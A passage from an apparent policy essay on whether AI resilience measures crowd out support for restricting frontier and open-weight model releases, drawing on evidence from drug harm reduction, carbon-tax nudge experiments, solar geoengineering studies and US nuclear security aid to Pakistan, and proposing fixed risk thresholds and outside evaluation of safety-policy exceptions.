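The suspicion does have some basis. The Drug Policy Alliance, an American campaign group, defines harm reduction to include reducing the harm done by punitive drug laws, and the medical journal article that Smith attacks counts decriminalisation as part of it. For many advocates, then, loosening the law is one of the aims. In the AI debate, Kapoor and Narayanan likewise defend resilience and oppose nonproliferation in the same essay, so a supporter of restrictions could reasonably wonder whether backing resilience means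 opposing nonproliferation. Toner and Bernardi et al. are more reassuring, since they want adaptation alongside delays or staged releases.

### The backlash of 2025

In the United States, harm reduction has recently proved easier to cut than prohibition. *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets*, an executive order President Trump signed on 24 July 2025, deals mainly with homelessness. It also directs the health secretary to ensure that discretionary grants from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration do not pay for harm reduction or safe consumption efforts that "only facilitate illegal drug use". If organisations that receive federal housing money run injection sites or knowingly distribute drug equipment, the attorney general is to review whether they have broken the law and bring civil or criminal cases where appropriate, and the housing secretary can freeze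 their funds.

Five days later SAMHSA sent grant recipients a letter. CHLPI (2025), a health-law centre at Harvard, objects that the letter presents harm reduction and treatment as an either-or choice. The evidence supports that objection, because people who had both methadone and clean needles had the lowest risk of hepatitis C. NACo (2025), the association of American counties, reports that the limits apply to new grants, so existing programmes had some time to find other money. The Network for Public Health Law criticises officials for accepting some measures against overdose while rejecting the principles behind them.

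Overdose deaths had been falling for nearly two years when Trump signed the order, but good results did not protect the programmes. Nobody knows how much harm reduction contributed to the fall, which made the programmes harder to defend. AI resilience programmes could be just as vulnerable. If voters come to see security teams for hospitals as a way of excusing AI companies from responsibility, a new government may cancel the teams without restricting the companies, leaving hospitals less protected.

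### Offering a cheap remedy beside a costly one

The clearest experiments on crowding-out come from climate policy, where Raimi (2022) notes that even the most effective behavioural measures achieve only a fraction of what a carbon tax or regulation could. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether such measures also reduce support for a carbon tax. The cheap measure was a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. Power companies would sign customers up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. The costly measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

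The researchers asked people to imagine they were policymakers. Some could choose only between the tax and doing nothing. Others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge. Later experiments instead varied which policy people voted on first.

| Set-up | Support for the tax alone, or before the nudge | Support for the tax with the nudge on offer, or after it |
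|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with more people | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's cost | 46% | 38% |
| New experiment, stressing the tax's cost | 45% | 26% |
| Same, with a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
| Order of the votes changed | 61% | 43% |
| Order changed, graduates of a policy school | 76% | 59% |

The differences in the two repeats were not statistically significant on their own, but the pattern across the experiments is consistent. The pension nudge had no effect, so people were not simply reluctant to approve two policies at once. The policy graduates' greater knowledge also made little difference, even though more than half of them had held a job in which they influenced public policy.

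People thought the nudge would cut emissions at least as much as the tax, although the tax would cut them far more. Hagmann and his colleagues suspect that people want to believe in a solution that costs them nothing. Their last experiment tested this by correcting the belief. Support for the tax was 70% when people voted on it first and 60% when they voted on the nudge first. It was 72% when the researchers told people that the nudge would have only a small effect, and 73% when they explained that the tax revenue could reduce other taxes. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80%.

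Springer Nature Communities' *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* also raises the opposite possibility, that a nudge might be a "foot in the door" that makes people willing to accept costlier measures later. The researchers did not test this, and all the votes they collected were hypothetical.

It is unclear which AI policy corresponds to the nudge. A programme to install updates in hospitals might reduce support for an international limit on training because it sounds painless by comparison. But if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that politicians find restrictions easier, restrictions would crowd out resilience. Hagmann's remedy works in both cases. A minister who launches a hospital programme should say that it will do little about engineered pathogens, and one who announces a limit on new models should say that it will do nothing about models people have already downloaded.

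### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is a closer match for harm reduction than a nudge, because spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet without cutting emissions at all, while a nudge cuts them slightly. Critics have long feared that even discussing geoengineering would weaken support for emissions cuts.

Merk et al. (2016) tested this in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* by giving 658 Germans €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets at €1 apiece. People who had read only about climate change bought 4.0 offsets on average, while those who had also read about geoengineering bought 4.6. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for attitudes and other characteristics. A third group that read a longer text about climate change bought 4.2, so the extra reading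 probably didn't explain the result. Of those told about geoengineering, 42% said it had made them more alarmed about climate change and 3% said it had made them less alarmed. The researchers had dropped nearly half of the people who completed the study, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the result applies to attentive readers.

Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote on a national carbon tax costing the average person $10 a month. Support was 65.5% among those told nothing about geoengineering and 68.7% among those who had read about it. This gap could easily be due to chance, though it was statistically significant after adjustments. The increase came from people with egalitarian or communitarian views, while support among the rest hardly changed.

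Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in both adjustments. The researchers had adjusted for some answers that people gave after reading about geoengineering, which can bias the result because the reading may have changed those answers. In their own experiment with 2,509 Americans, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues adjusted only for answers given beforehand, and found that balanced information about geoengineering had no significant effect on average support for eight policies to cut emissions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, also found no significant effect when 2,284 Americans could donate money they had earned in the study to climate charities. Together these studies make a large fall in support unlikely, but they give little reason to expect a rise.

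Presentation seems to matter more than the information. Raimi and others found in 2019 that people became less supportive of cutting emissions when they read that geoengineering would largely solve the problem, while a more moderate description did not have this effect. Merk and Wagner tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users and found little effect in either direction, except with extreme messengers and framings.

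These results may differ from those for the nudge because geoengineering frightens people, and because participants in most of these studies only learned about it and could not vote for it. An AI resilience programme could resemble either the nudge or geoengineering. A programme launched after a wave of attacks would remind voters of the danger, while one advertised as making the country "AI-proof" would encourage them to stop worrying.

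None of the geoengineering studies tested companies or governments, a limitation Merk et al. acknowledge in their own study. An oil company might gain a great deal by exaggerating what geoengineering can do, whereas a voter gains little. AI developers have a similar interest in telling legislators that better defences make limits on new models unnecessary.

### Helping a country that already has the bomb

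In nuclear policy, governments have had to choose between preventing proliferation and making it safer when prevention fails. Feaver and Niou (1996) note in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* that denying countries critical materials to prevent proliferation makes it more likely that those who build a bomb anyway will have an unsafe arsenal. The United States can condemn a new nuclear state and hope to persuade it to disarm, strike to prevent a state from getting the weapons, or give up on prevention and assist with safety.

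In their model, the right choice depends on how much Washington cares about stopping the spread itself. A purist, roughly, puts that aim first, while a pragmatist will trade some of it for safer weapons. The choice also depends on the new state's size, its friendliness to the United States, its appetite for risk, and whether it has no weapon yet, has one it hasn't deployed, is deploying its weapons or has finished deploying them.

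Feaver and Niou model the case of a small enemy such as North Korea as a signalling game, in which each side acts on what the other's moves reveal about it. North Korea wants the United States never to attack, whatever kind of government Washington has, and the United States wants North Korea never to deploy a weapon. Washington therefore has a reason to look like a purist until deployment, even if it would help afterwards. If everyone expects it to help, the next country has less reason to stop.

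The arithmetic is the same as for drug use. Suppose every arsenal carries the same yearly risk of theft or unauthorised use, and American help halves it. If the prospect of help persuades one more state to build a bomb, and that state is helped too, the two arsenals together carry as much risk as the first did without help. This leaves out the added danger of war when more states have nuclear weapons, which would make the result worse.

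After Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States chose to give it limited help in protecting them. The Bush administration spent almost $100 million over six years on a secret programme to secure the arsenal, according to Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007). The Stimson Center describes it as an attempt to repeat the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Grotto and Hammer's *Nuclear Security Cooperation Between the United States and Pakistan* lists intrusion detectors, fencing, helicopters, night-vision goggles, and advice on screening staff for loyalty and mental stability. Pakistan's government was reluctant to reveal details of its arsenal, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the help improved its security.

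Washington withheld permissive action links from Pakistan. These locks stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times report that nuclear scientists in the government favoured sharing them, but lawyers and diplomats ruled that doing so would break American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some officials also feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons, and the Pakistanis suspected that the locks might hide a "kill switch".

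There is no good evidence that this help encouraged anyone else to build a bomb. North Korea tested one in 2006, but it had been working towards that for decades. The treatment of India is more worrying. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their usual rule against trading with states outside the treaty, and Pakistan then asked for the same exemption. Being allowed to buy fuel and reactors is a much larger reward than fences and training, which may be why others wanted it.

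Most AI harm reduction rewards the developer even less than fences rewarded Pakistan. A better-protected hospital in Ohio gives Z.ai no reason to publish another model, though it may give the company an excuse. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) makes a proposal closer to the nuclear case. It suggests that the United States develop better safeguards for open-weight models and share them with China, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. The parallel depends on safeguards that users can't remove, because a criminal with a downloaded model, unlike a state with a warhead, doesn't want them to work. Nobody has yet built such safeguards for published weights.

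### Marginal risk and the ratchet

The strongest reason to think that one spread makes another more likely comes from how developers judge releases rather than from public opinion. They often look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what already available tools allow. This is sensible for a single decision, because once thousands of people have GLM-5.3, withholding a slightly weaker model deprives honest users of it and does little to stop a criminal.

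Repeating the test causes trouble, because each release raises the baseline for judging the next. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises total risk by no more than 10%. After eight releases at that limit, total risk has more than doubled, although nobody has broken the rule. A developer can loosen the test further by comparing its model with what rivals will probably publish in four months. The release then seems to add only four months of risk, but if every developer reasons this way, their releases make the prediction come true.

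Companies have written versions of this reasoning into their safety policies. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri et al., 2025) quotes a clause from OpenAI's April 2025 policy. If another developer releases a system with a dangerous level of capability, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that area. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, share information to support its claim, and remain more protective than the other developer.

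Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in 2025. The company could lower its required safeguards if a rival had already passed the same danger level without equivalent protection, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's framework that year, whether the company adopted its own protections might depend on whether others adopted them too.

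OpenAI's conditions are better than none, and limiting the change to one area is valuable because a rival's hacking model is no reason to relax safeguards on biology. The weakest condition is the promise to stay more protective than the rival. If two careful companies compete, each has to stay more protective than the other, so neither can be the first to weaken its safeguards. But if the rival is an open-weight developer whose safeguards users can remove in an afternoon, almost anything is more protective, and the least careful developer in the world then sets the minimum standard for everyone.

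Coggins and colleagues add that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advice of the company's safety group, although the board can reverse the decision. They conclude that the policy guarantees no protection. That judgement is a little harsh, since almost any policy that a company enforces on itself would fail by their method. But it shows why the conditions would mean more if someone outside the company checked them.

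### What followed GLM-5.3

The best-known cases involving GLM-5.3 suggest that accepting one spread does not always make developers careless about the next. Z.ai delayed its own release, and Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, although it could have argued that GLM-5.3 had made them almost irrelevant.

Both companies may have had other motives, since the prospect of an American ban on Chinese open models made looking responsible commercially valuable. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that each developer decides for itself whether to release, so a developer can be more careful than its predecessor and still raise the total risk, as Moonshot probably did.

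Calls for limits on frontier development also grew after the release. In an article published about four weeks later, Hedlin describes AI safety as a leading concern that month among policymakers, industry and experts. He links to Congressman Ro Khanna's proposal for an AI regulatory agency and to a post by Dario Amodei with "we must pace the frontier" in its URL. He also notes that some safety experts expect a ban on open-weight models.

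Hedlin opposes such a ban, and one of his reasons reverses the crowding-out argument. He thinks the United States would find it easier to agree on limits with China if it published strong open models itself, because both governments would then be giving up something comparable. If Washington proposed rules that bound only Chinese developers, Beijing would probably see them as an attack on its industry. This is plausible, but the United States would have to spread more capability now in return for an agreement that may never come.

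Other writers do show the loss of urgency that advocates of restriction fear. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run but prefers to wait instead of using political capital on an immediate ban. The reasoning is that closed models stay about six months ahead, which would give time to warn people and prepare if open models became dangerous. Here harm reduction does crowd out support for restrictions, but that is not obviously a mistake, because if six months of preparation were enough, restrictions would be less useful and people should want them less. The reasoning fails for capabilities that take years to defend against, where waiting could eliminate the options that Barnett fears governments will lose.

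It is too early to infer much from the months since August. Z.ai decided on its delay before anyone could react to its model, and the October attacks frightened people for separate reasons. More importantly, no government has yet adopted harm reduction for AI on a scale that could make voters complacent, so the political claim has hardly been tested.

Researchers could test part of it cheaply by copying Hagmann's design. One group could vote on mandatory testing of new models, and another on the same tests with a hospital security programme also on offer. If 70% of the first group supported the tests, a study with about 550 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting support eight points lower in the second. Another version could offer the programme alone and then add the tests, to find out whether restrictions reduce support for resilience measures.

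### Rules that could keep prevention going

Governments can reduce the risk without waiting for that evidence. One precaution is to fund emergency response and the testing of unreleased models separately. Hospitals under attack will always seem more urgent than testing a model that nobody has released, so if one agency pays for both from the same budget, each emergency will tend to take staff from testing. A legislature could fund testing for several years at a time and pay for emergency response from a reserve. However, officials couldn't easily move money when an emergency really is more important, and legislators could still cut either budget.

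Fixed thresholds would deal with the ratchet more directly. A regulator could keep the marginal test but also cap the total increase in risk from a set date. If each release may add 10% to the existing risk and the cap is 50% above the starting level, four releases raise the risk by 46% and the fifth fails. Nobody can measure total risk that precisely, so the cap would have to be defined by specific abilities, such as leading a novice through making a known pathogen.

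Toner's point about falling costs still applies to such thresholds. Once many people have a capability, enforcing the old threshold mostly punishes developers who obey it. At that point, regulators should retire it openly, explain why, and have the next one ready. If they set the next threshold only after a model has passed it, they will again have to judge marginal risk.

Exceptions also need stated conditions that are controlled by someone other than the beneficiary. A company that wants to relax its safeguards because of a rival could have to show an outside evaluator, such as CAISI or AISI, that the rival's model is as dangerous as the company claims. The exception could cover one capability and expire after six months unless the evaluator renews it. San Francisco clinics used to give out one new needle for each used one. They probably had a good health reason to drop this rule, since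 people without a used needle also need clean ones, but a rule that the people running a programme can waive will seldom last once it becomes inconvenient.

The treaty that kept American warhead locks out of Pakistan was harder to waive. It maintained the distinction between making an arsenal safer and sharing weapons technology through two administrations, against the advice of many of the government's own nuclear experts. The drawback was that Pakistan had to rely on locks it says it developed itself to secure weapons those experts considered among the most vulnerable to terrorists.
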